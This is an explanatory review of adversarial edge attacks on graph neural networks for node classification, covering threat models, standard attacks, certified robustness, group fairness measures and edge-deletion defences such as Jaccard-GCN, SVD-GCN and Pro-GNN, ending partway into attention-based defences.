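# Defending graph neural networks against adversarial edge changes: tested defences, certified guarantees and fairness under attack

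## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and the measures used

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as users joined by friendships, bank accounts joined by transfers or papers joined by citations. Its most common task is to classify nodes, for example by sorting accounts into honest and fraudulent or papers by topic. It does this by combining each node's own data with the data of the nodes linked to it. The links usually raise accuracy, but they also make the model vulnerable, because an attacker who cannot change a node's own data may still be able to add or delete a few links near it, which can be enough to change how the model classifies it.

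Researchers have responded with defences, which change the graph or the model so that hostile links do less damage, and with certificates, which are proofs that a prediction cannot change if the attacker makes no more than a stated number of changes. They mostly evaluate both by accuracy. GNNs can also treat demographic groups unequally, and a method that preserves accuracy under attack does not necessarily keep the treatment of those groups equal.

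### Classifying nodes from their links

A graph has $n$ nodes and a set of edges between them. The adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table in which the entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node, which might describe the words in a paper or a user's age and hobbies. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) defines node classification as a task in which the model receives the labels of some nodes and must predict the rest.

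The task is semi-supervised when the model trains on the features and links of all the nodes but on the labels of only a few. Cora, a citation network that turns up in most experiments in this field, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of the total. Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), remains the usual undefended baseline. Each of its layers computes

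$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that a node's own data count alongside its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds weights that the model learns in training, and the model applies the same weights at every node. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, and usually replaces negative numbers with zero.

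For a single node $v$ the same formula reads

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $\tilde d_v$ is $v$'s entry in $\tilde D$. Each node collects the representations of its neighbours, weights them by how many links the two ends have, and adds them up. This step is message passing. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, with a final function (softmax) that turns the last layer's scores into class probabilities. After two layers a node's prediction depends on everything within two links of it, so an attacker can influence the prediction from a distance.

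Pooling information from neighbours helps most under class homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Attackers usually add links between nodes that have little in common.

### What one added link can do

A simplified model shows how one added edge can change a prediction. Each node has a single score, which the model averages with its neighbours' scores. A positive mean puts the node in class A and a negative mean puts it in class B. If a node and its two neighbours all score 1, the mean is 1 and the node belongs to A. If an attacker then links it to a node scoring −4, the mean becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25, and the prediction changes to B. If the node had ten neighbours scoring 1, the same link would lower the mean only to 7/12, about 0.58, and the node would stay in A.

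| Hostile links added (each scoring −4) | Mean, node with 2 neighbours | Mean, node with 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −0.07 |

The attack on the well-connected node succeeds only at the third link. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real models, too, nodes with many links typically resist attack better. It also reports that many earlier evaluations underrepresented such nodes among their targets, which made the attacks look more effective than they were.

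Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, describe this weakness statistically. An added link acts as an extra data point in an average, and a single data point can move an average any distance if it is extreme enough. They acknowledge that a real attacker has less freedom, since a link can only bring in the representation of an existing node. Still, in the one attacked neighbourhood they plotted, outliers making up about a quarter of the inputs were enough to push the result outside the region spanned by the clean points.

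A GCN's degree weighting can give a new account's message more weight than a plain mean would, because the weight on a message from $u$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u}$. A new account whose only link goes to the target has $\tilde d_u = 2$, while an established account with 99 links has $\tilde d_u = 100$, so the new account's message carries about seven times the weight.

### What the attacker may do

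A threat model defines what changes an attacker can make, when they can make them, what they are trying to achieve and what they know. Papers in this field differ on all of these points, and results from different threat models are not comparable.

The edge budget $\Delta$ caps the number of links the attacker may add or delete. Writing $A'$ for the altered adjacency matrix, the constraint is

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

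Attack budgets usually scale with the size of the target. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) summarises its results at a budget equal to a node's number of links for attacks on that node alone, and at 2.5% or 5% of all links for attacks on the whole test set. On a graph with 8,000 links, 5% is 400 changes, which is a lot for any real adversary to make but very little per node when spread over thousands of nodes.

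Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then changes the graph used for prediction. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how the changes will affect training. It is also the natural case for datasets like Cora, where the nodes to be classified are already part of the graph during training.

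A local attack targets the prediction for one node, while a global attack tries to reduce accuracy over the whole test set. Local attacks can be direct, where the attacker changes the target's own links, or indirect. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call the indirect form an influencer attack and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account the fraudster does not control.

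A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the data. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and attacks that. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels, though some authors use the term for attackers who have a surrogate and some of the labels. White-box access is unrealistic in most deployments, but defenders study it as the worst case, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less.

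In fraud detection, criminals control some of the links because they create them. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) models a money launderer who reroutes illicit transfers through other accounts involved in laundering. The launderer cannot alter anyone's legitimate transactions and, in this model, does not add or remove transfers. Attackers can control some links in social networks too, though *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that they often control only a few bot accounts.

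These cases are much narrower than the standard threat model, in which the attacker can change the link between any two nodes until the budget runs out. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) argue that rewriting existing links requires privileged access and that adding new fake accounts is more feasible. They simulate gangs doing this in spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. The effect on the targeted node is much the same as when only links change, because it gains a new neighbour with misleading data. But the attacker also chooses the new account's features, which a budget on links alone does not cover.

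### Four standard attacks

Finding the best set of changes by brute force is infeasible. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are about 5 × 10³⁰ ways to change five of them. Links are also either present or absent, so an attacker cannot adjust them slightly, as one can the pixels of an image. Four methods for getting around these problems recur in the literature.

Nettack (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) targets one node and maximises the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the original class. It works on a simplified GCN without the nonlinearity. At each step it scores every permitted change by the difference it would produce and makes the best one, repeating until it has used up the budget. It can alter features as well as links, and it rejects changes that would visibly distort the distribution of link counts across the graph, so that the attack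 is harder to notice.

Metattack minimises the attacker's loss *after* the model has trained on the altered graph, which makes it a global poisoning attack. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write the problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

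Here $\hat G$ is the altered graph, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and the two losses are those of the attacker and the model's trainer. The method treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure and differentiates through the whole training run to compute how each possible link change would affect the final loss. It then makes the most damaging change, one at a time. The attacker does not know the test labels, so it uses either the training labels or labels predicted by its own model. Zügner and Günnemann could reduce the performance of GNNs below that of a simple baseline that ignores the links.

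Projected gradient descent (PGD) minimises an attack loss summed over all nodes, for example the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, let each possible link change take any value between 0 and 1, which makes ordinary gradient steps possible. After each step, they project the values back so that their sum stays within the budget. They then treat the final values as probabilities, draw several random sets of changes and keep the most damaging set within the budget.

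Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) optimises the same kind of objective but considers only a random block of node pairs at a time, keeping the promising ones and redrawing the rest. This saves memory, because plain PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that such an attack needs around 20 GB on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 nodes. With PR-BCD and a variant for a more scalable GNN, they attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes and ran global attacks on one of 2.5 million. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) later extended the block method to poisoning.

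The 2021 paper also found that many earlier global attacks used their budgets poorly because they maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which keeps growing as an already wrong prediction becomes more wrong. On PubMed, with a budget of 1% of the links, such an attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model had misclassified from the start. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary could double the strength of the attack. Any robustness figure obtained with a cross-entropy attack is therefore likely to be too high.

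Changing a single link can be enough to make a GCN misclassify a node. Ngo and colleagues used a surrogate model to attack a carefully tuned GCN on Cora, targeting nodes that the GCN had classified correctly. In the evasion setting, where the GCN is not retrained, one change made it misclassify 29.6% of the targets with Nettack, 29.3% with PGD and 32.1% with PR-BCD. When the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, the rates were 33.5%, 31.7% and 32.8%. The targets deliberately included the best- and worst-connected nodes and those with the largest and smallest margins, so these rates do not describe a random sample of nodes. A simple baseline that picks links from node degrees and features, without gradients, made the GCN misclassify 13.2% of the targets in the evasion setting.

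### Attacks bound robustness from above, certificates from below

Let $r$ be the largest budget at which no permitted set of link changes can alter a given node's prediction. A defender would like to know $r$, but finding it exactly usually takes too much computation for real models. An attack that flips the prediction with $k$ changes proves that $r$ is at most $k-1$, and a certificate for budget $c$ proves that $r$ is at least $c$.

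In the averaging example, both bounds are easy to find. Suppose no node in the graph scores below −4. For the node with ten neighbours, the scores, including its own, sum to 11. The worst single change is to add a link to a node scoring −4, since deleting a neighbour that scores 1 lowers the sum by only 1. Two changes can therefore lower the sum to no less than 3, which is still positive, so this argument is a certificate for a budget of two. Adding three such links brings the sum to −1, which is a successful attack. The bounds therefore meet, and $r$ is exactly 2. In a trained GCN with several layers and thousands of nodes, they rarely meet.

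A failed attack proves nothing about $r$, because a better attack might have succeeded. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that weak attacks had made popular defences look much stronger than they were. A missing certificate is also inconclusive, because the node may be vulnerable or the proof technique may be too imprecise to show that it is safe.

The same logic applies to a whole test set. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly, an attack limited to three edge changes per node makes it misclassify 25 of those 80, and a certificate covers 30 of the 80 at the same budget. Accuracy against the best possible attacker with that budget is then at most 55% and at least 30%. The lower figure is the certified accuracy, the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified. The remaining 25 nodes withstood this attack but are not certified, so it is unknown whether a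 better attack could change their classification. The guarantee holds only within its threat model, so a proof about links among existing nodes does not cover fake accounts that join later.

### Two measures of group fairness

Accuracy is an average over everyone, so it can hide large differences between groups. Fairness research on GNNs compares groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as gender, age or region, and mostly reports two gaps between them. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) defines both gaps for a yes-or-no prediction $\hat y$, a true label $y$ and two groups, $s=0$ and $s=1$.

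The statistical parity difference is the gap in how often the model gives each group the positive prediction:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat y=1 \mid s=1)|.$$

Suppose a lender's model rates 50 of 100 borrowers in one region as creditworthy, and 30 of 100 in another. ΔSP is then |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. With more than two classes, *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) adds up the gaps for all classes and halves the total.

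The equal opportunity difference looks only at people who truly belong to the positive class:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |P(\hat y = 1 \mid y=1, s=0) - P(\hat y=1 \mid y=1, s=1)|.$$

Suppose 50 borrowers in the first region and 30 in the second would repay. The model approves 45 of those 50 (0.90) and 18 of those 30 (0.60), so ΔEO is 0.30. Its other approvals go to people who would default. A perfect model would approve all 80 of these borrowers and no one else, so ΔEO would be zero but ΔSP would be 0.20. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) defends keeping both measures. ΔSP does not account for who qualifies, but the labels used to compute ΔEO may reflect past exclusion.

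Neither number means much without accuracy beside it. A model that rejects everyone scores a perfect zero on both.

Links can widen these gaps even without an attack. Dai and Wang compared a GCN with an ordinary neural network that uses only node features. Two of their three datasets come from Pokec, a Slovak social network, with region as the sensitive attribute and a user's field of work as the label. The third covers about 400 NBA basketball players, with nationality (US or overseas) as the sensitive attribute and above-median salary as the label. All figures are percentages, with the features-only network first and the GCN second in each pair.

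| Dataset | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.3 → 70.2 | 3.8 → 9.9 | 2.2 → 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | 63.1 → 70.5 | 3.3 → 9.6 | 7.1 → 12.8 |
| NBA | 63.6 → 71.2 | 6.0 → 7.9 | 6.1 → 17.8 |

The GCN is more accurate and less fair on all three graphs, although the ΔSP difference on the small NBA graph is within the spread of the five runs. Dai and Wang attribute the effect to homophily in the sensitive attribute. In Pokec-z, about 95% of links join users from the same region, so message passing makes the representations of users in the same region more similar and separates them from those of users in the other region. The predictions then become more correlated with region. An attacker can also add links chosen to make predictions less fair, and *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that such attacks succeed without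 a significant drop in accuracy.

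## Defences that delete or relearn edges

A defender who can recognise adversarial edges can remove them before the model uses the graph. The earliest defences of this kind, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN, date from 2019 and 2020, and newer papers still use them as baselines. They rely on two patterns in the edges that attacks of the time changed.

### What early attacks had in common

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found that attacks tended to add links rather than delete them, and that the added links mostly joined the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one example, Nettack targeted a paper with three citation links. It deleted a link to a paper with a fairly similar vocabulary and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target. Adding links works well for the attacker because a new neighbour affects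 every number in the average that message passing computes, while changing one feature of the target affects only one.

The other regularity concerns the graph's spectrum, the set of singular values of its adjacency matrix. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a singular value. Patterns with large singular values capture broad structure, such as communities of densely linked nodes, while those with small values capture local detail and are often called high-frequency. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, found that Nettack changed the small singular values but hardly changed the large ones. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack quickly raised the matrix's rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values,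 and that deleting the hostile links lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones.

Both regularities describe attacks on undefended models. Linking the target to a very dissimilar node does the most damage to a plain GCN, but an attacker can choose other edges.

### Jaccard-GCN

Wu and colleagues first let the GCN learn a weight for each link during training. After a Nettack attack, the ordinary GCN misclassified one test node with 0.998 confidence, while the version with learned weights classified it correctly with 0.912 confidence. That version had learned low weights for most links between nodes with no features in common, so they proposed a simpler defence that deletes such links before training.

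Their measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which suits yes-or-no features such as whether a paper contains a given word. For nodes $u$ and $v$,

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words that both papers contain, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the words that only $u$ or only $v$ contains. Suppose paper $u$ contains 20 words from the vocabulary, its neighbour $v$ contains 15, and they share 4. Then $J = 4/(11+16+4) \approx 0.13$. If another neighbour $w$ contains 18 words and shares none of them with $u$, then $J = 0/(18+20+0) = 0$. In their experiments Wu and colleagues deleted only links with a score of exactly 0, so the link to $v$ stays and the link to $w$ goes.

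They tested the filter on Citeseer and on a citation graph that they call Cora-ML, although it is the size of Cora. In each graph they attacked 40 nodes: the 10 that the model classified most confidently, the 10 with the lowest scores and 20 chosen at random. They attacked with Nettack, two gradient methods adapted from attacks on image classifiers, and their own improvement on one of these, then retrained the model on the altered graph. The paper does not give the edge budget.

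Under each of the four attacks, the undefended GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly. With the filter, it classified between 60% and 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML and between 77.5% and 82.5% on Citeseer. Each target node counts for 2.5 points, so small differences between the attacks mean little. On the clean graphs, the filter barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. These clean-graph figures exclude runs that Wu and colleagues discarded for unusually low accuracy.

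All four attacks targeted individual nodes. Wu and colleagues did not test the filter against a global attack such as Metattack, or against an attacker who knew about it. With a threshold of 0, the filter keeps an adversarial edge if the two nodes it connects share even one word.

### SVD-GCN

Entezari and colleagues took their idea from image classification, where JPEG compression removes some adversarial noise by discarding fine detail. Their method compresses the graph. It computes the SVD of the adjacency matrix and keeps only the $r$ largest singular values:

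$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. $A_r$ is the rank-$r$ matrix closest to the original. The method compresses the feature matrix in the same way and trains the GCN on the two compressed matrices.

A small example shows why this can work. A graph has two groups of ten nodes, and each node is linked to itself and to every other node in its group, but to none in the other group. The adjacency matrix has two non-zero singular values, both equal to 10. An attacker then links node $a$ in one group to node $b$ in the other. The two large singular values change to 10.1 and 9.9, and two new ones appear, both about 0.9. Rebuilding the matrix from only the two large singular values reduces the weight of the attacker's link from 1 to 0.19 and keeps genuine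 links between different nodes within 0.01 of 1. It also creates weak new links, such as those of weight 0.09 between $a$ and each of the other nine nodes in $b$'s group.

Entezari and colleagues based their choice of $r$ on the attacker's budget. In their tests, Nettack could make $d+2$ changes for a target with $d$ links. The largest singular value of that many changes around one node is $\sqrt{d+2}$, or 3 for a node with seven links. If $\sigma_r$ is larger than $\sqrt{d+2}$, the compression should discard the attack. They estimated that at $r=10$, fewer than 0.4% of nodes in each of their graphs had too many links to meet this condition. The argument is a rule of thumb and not a certificate, because the SVD of a sum of two matrices is not the sum of their SVDs.

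They attacked 40 nodes in each of five random splits of the data, letting Nettack alter features as well as links. The table gives the percentage of target nodes classified correctly at $r=10$.

| Dataset | GCN, clean | GCN, Nettack | SVD-GCN, clean | SVD-GCN, Nettack | SVD-GCN, LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 83 | 2 | 80 | 64 | 31 |
| Cora-ML | 82 | 1 | 76 | 59 | 35 |
| PoliticalBlogs | 90 | 9 | 84 | 62 | 38 |

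To their credit, the defence's designers also built an attack to get past the compression. This attack, LowBlow (last column), mixes some of the graph's large patterns into Nettack's changes, and it roughly halved the defended accuracy. The designers argued that LowBlow visibly distorts the distribution of link counts. When they allowed only changes that preserve this distribution, the attack again affected the small singular values, which the compression discards. They concluded that their defence can always counter unnoticeable attacks, but one attack and one definition of "noticeable" are weak support for such a general claim. They did not test a global attack or Nettack's indirect version.

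### Pro-GNN

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph once and then train on the result. Jin and colleagues argued that a graph cleaned in advance may not suit the classifier, and designed Pro-GNN to learn both together. It treats the adjacency matrix itself as unknown. Given the attacked matrix $A$, it looks for a new symmetric matrix $S$, with entries between 0 and 1, and for model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

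$$\|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat L X) + \gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, \mathcal Y_L).$$

- The term $\|A-S\|_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the old entries and the new ones. It keeps $S$ close to the graph received, on the assumption that the attacker changed only a small part of it.
- The sum of all entries, $\|S\|_1$, penalises links in general and so favours a sparse graph.
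- The nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it pushes small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank, much as in SVD-GCN.
- The trace term measures how much linked nodes differ in their features. With $\hat L$ the normalised Laplacian matrix of $S$, it equals $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\|x_i/\sqrt{d_i}-x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$, where $x_i$ is node $i$'s feature vector and $d_i$ its total link weight. A strong link between dissimilar nodes is therefore expensive, as in a gradual version of the Jaccard filter.
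- The last term is the GCN's ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes $\mathcal Y_L$, computed on $S$ instead of $A$.

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. Pro-GNN alternates between updating $S$ and training the GCN on it for several steps. To update $S$, it takes a gradient step using the smooth terms, then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and afterwards from every entry, stopping at zero each time. Finally, it makes $S$ symmetric and clips its entries to the range from 0 to 1.

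Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Polblogs, a network of political blogs without node features. Their main attack was Metattack, with budgets of up to 25% of the links, or about 1,270 changes on their version of Cora. They trained all the models on the altered graphs and averaged ten runs. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on the clean graph, then at the 25% budget. The last column shows a GCN that ignores the links, so the attack cannot affect it.

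| Dataset | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5 → 47.5 | 82.1 → 60.8 | 80.6 → 52.1 | 83.0 → 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 → 56.9 | 72.1 → 59.9 | 70.7 → 57.2 | 73.3 → 69.0 | 63.8 |
| PubMed | 87.2 → 75.5 | 87.1 → 83.7 | 83.4 → 82.7 | 87.3 → 86.8 | 84.1 |
| Polblogs | 95.7 → 49.2 | – | 95.3 → 48.7 | 93.2 → 63.2 | 51.8 |

The last column matters most. At this budget, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN did worse than a model that ignores the links on every graph where they could run. Pro-GNN did better than that model on all four graphs, so it was getting useful information from the damaged graph. On Polblogs it ran without the feature term. Its advantage on PubMed was under three points, and the attack there was an approximation of Metattack that needs less computation.

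Joint training helped mainly against small attacks. When Jin and colleagues cleaned Cora's graph before training, accuracy at a 5% budget was 73.7%, compared with 82.3% for the joint version. At 25%, the two-stage version was slightly more accurate, at 70.6% compared with 69.7%. Of the penalties, the nuclear norm contributed most.

Jin and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN against Nettack, with one to five changes per target, and against random added links, up to the number already in the graph. Pro-GNN was the best defence in most of the Nettack tests and all the random-link tests. But the Nettack targets all had more than ten links, which makes them the hardest nodes to attack. They did not try evasion attacks or any attack designed around Pro-GNN, and Mujkanovic and colleagues later showed how much difference a well-informed attacker makes.

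### Newer ways of scoring edges

Recent work mostly keeps the plan of scoring each link and deleting the worst, and changes the score. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, scores a link by how badly the trained model preserves it. The method trains a GNN, takes each node's representation from the hidden layer, and builds a second graph that joins each node to its nearest neighbours among those representations. It then compares the Laplacian matrices of the original graph, $L_X$, and of the new one, $L_Y$. With $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_s$ the largest eigenvalues of $L_Y^{+}L_X$ (where $L_Y^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L_Y$) and $v_1,\dots,v_s$ their eigenvectors, the score of a link between $p$ and $q$ is

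$$\mathrm{Spade}(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \zeta_i\,\big(v_i(p)-v_i(q)\big)^2.$$

A link has a high score when the two nodes it joins in the original graph are far apart in the model's representation of that graph. Wang deleted the 20% of links with the highest scores.

The introduction mentions three models and three datasets, but the results cover only a two-layer GCN on CiteSeer. Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. The attack then linked correctly classified test nodes to nearby nodes of other classes.

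| Links added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 14.9% (the most this attack could add) | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The pruned graph's accuracy barely changes under attack, as Wang stresses, but it starts 2.2 points below the unpruned graph's and overtakes it only at the strongest attack, by 0.1 points. That lead amounts to one paper in CiteSeer's standard test set of 1,000. Wang also picked the best test accuracy over 200 rounds of training, which can change the result by much more than one paper. The graph was pruned before the attack, so pruning could not have removed any adversarial edges, and the experiment does not show whether the score can identify them.

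The evidence is better for a related score that applies to nodes. *Spectrally unstable nodes drive reliability failures in graph learning* (Wang, 2024) averages similar edge scores around each node, leaves the most unstable nodes out of training, and afterwards fills in their labels from their neighbours. When Metattack had already altered the Cora graph, leaving out the most unstable 5% of nodes raised accuracy from 62.9% to 70.9%, averaged over three kinds of GNN, while leaving out a random 5% gave 62.2%. The Jaccard filter remained competitive. With a GCN on Cora under Metattack, it reached 71.5%, against 66.5% for the new method. SVD-GCN's approach lowered accuracy in five of six settings under Nettack, the attack that Entezari and colleagues designed it to counter. In one of those settings, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 29.2%.

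Two methods from 2026 learn the score for each link or draw it from text. In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) present ProGAP. They attack a large graph themselves, so that they know which links are hostile, and train a detector on it. The detector scores each link with a weighted mix of the output of a GCN applied to the surrounding structure and the similarity of the two nodes' features. To move to a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector fixed and learns only small adjustments to the features of vulnerable nodes, such as those with few links. It then deletes links that score below a threshold.

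When Metattack changed 25% and 50% of the links in Cora, ProGAP's accuracy fell from 80.5% on the clean graph to 77.4% and 77.3%, respectively. Jaccard-GCN's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 64.6% and 48.3%, and SVD-GCN's from 77.8% to 63.9% and 44.1%. With 25% of links changed, ProGAP's accuracy dropped to 62.8% without the structural part of its score and to 65.7% without feature similarity. This suggests that similarity alone, the basis of the Jaccard filter, is too weak a signal.

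Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, kept the simple similarity rule and improved the features. They used a language model to turn each node's text into numbers, then deleted links whose ends had a low cosine similarity. With one such set of features, accuracy on PubMed under Metattack rose from 84.9% to 94.2%, above the 93.1% that the same model reached on the clean graph. Presumably the filter also deleted genuine links between papers on different topics, which were not helping the classifier. On Cora, the filter barely changed accuracy, which went from 78.0% to 77.9%.

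*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) scores edges by how much they affect a quantity in a theoretical bound on test error.

Comparisons between these papers need care, because each team runs its rivals' methods itself. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, train a network called GPR-GAE to undo random damage to a graph, and report between 79.4% and 81.6% accuracy on clean Cora when they combine it with a GCN. Xue and colleagues report 66.1% for GPR-GAE on clean Cora. One team tested evasion and the other poisoning, and a gap that large on an undamaged graph reflects the difference in set-up more than the quality of the defence.

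### What deletion and relearning cost

Any filter deletes some genuine links, and because hostile links are rare, even a good filter can delete more genuine links than hostile ones. Suppose a graph has 5,000 genuine links and 250 hostile ones, and a filter catches 90% of the hostile links while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. It deletes 225 hostile links and 500 genuine ones. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm each hostile link does, and on a graph that nobody has attacked, every deleted link is genuine. In its authors' own tests, SVD-GCN's accuracy on clean graphs was three to six points below the plain GCN's. The loss may also fall unevenly on demographic groups. Deletion also cannot restore links the attacker removed, although SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN can in principle give weight to missing links.

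Similarity filters also rely on class homophily. They delete links between nodes with different features because such nodes probably belong to different classes, and links across classes usually mislead a GCN. Where links across classes are normal, this filtering removes real information. For example, a fraudster's account may deal mostly with honest customers, and that pattern may be what reveals the fraud. Pro-GNN's feature term has the same problem. Low rank does not by itself require homophily, since a network in which two groups link only to each other also has low rank.

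The right threshold varies even among homophilous graphs. Ma and colleagues found that graphs with higher homophily typically need a lower threshold, so a defender who has only the attacked graph must know something about the clean one to set it. Xue and colleagues tested ProGAP on two heterophilous networks of web pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, and report that it beat the other defences there under Metattack at budgets of 10% and 25%.

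The main limitation of SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN is computation. Real graphs are sparse, and a GCN needs to store only the links that exist, but a low-rank or relearned matrix generally has a number for every pair of nodes. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) identifies this problem as common among effective defences. PubMed has about 44,000 links, but its full matrix has 389 million entries. The full matrix for OGB-arXiv, a citation network with 169,343 nodes and about 1.2 million links, has 28.7 billion entries, or about 115 GB at four bytes each. Pro-GNN has to hold such a matrix and repeatedly recompute its SVD during training, and the time for a full SVD grows with the cube of the number of nodes. In Xue and colleagues' timings, SVD-GCN took 4 seconds on Cora and 170 on PubMed, which has about eight times as many nodes, while ProGAP took 4 and 10 seconds.

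SVD-GCN ran out of memory when Lee and Park tried it on OGB-arXiv. Jaccard-GCN, which only checks each existing link once, ran but hardly helped. They computed a PR-BCD attack on an undefended GCN, with a budget of 25% of the target nodes' links, and applied it to both models. The plain GCN's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 43.1%, and Jaccard-GCN's from 67.6% to 43.9%.

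## Defences that reweight messages by attention

A defender can also keep every link and change how much the message sent along it counts. The network computes a weight for each link as it runs, and the weights can differ between layers and change during training. This takes one number per existing link, so it avoids the full matrices that make SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN hard to run on large graphs. Like the Jaccard filter, it cannot restore a link that the attacker has deleted.

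### Ordinary graph attention

A GCN's weights depend only on how many links the two nodes have. A graph attention network (GAT) learns its weights from the nodes' representations. In each layer it computes a score $e_{uv}$ for every neighbour $v$ of node $u$, and for $u$ itself, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$e_{uv} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[W h_u \,\|\, W h_v]\big), \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{\exp(e_{uv})}{\sum_{w\in N(u)\cup\{u\}}\exp(e_{uw})}.$$

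The symbol $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, LeakyReLU is a nonlinear function that shrinks negative numbers, and the model learns the vector $a$ and the matrix $W$. Node $u$'s new representation is the weighted sum of the vectors $W h_v$.

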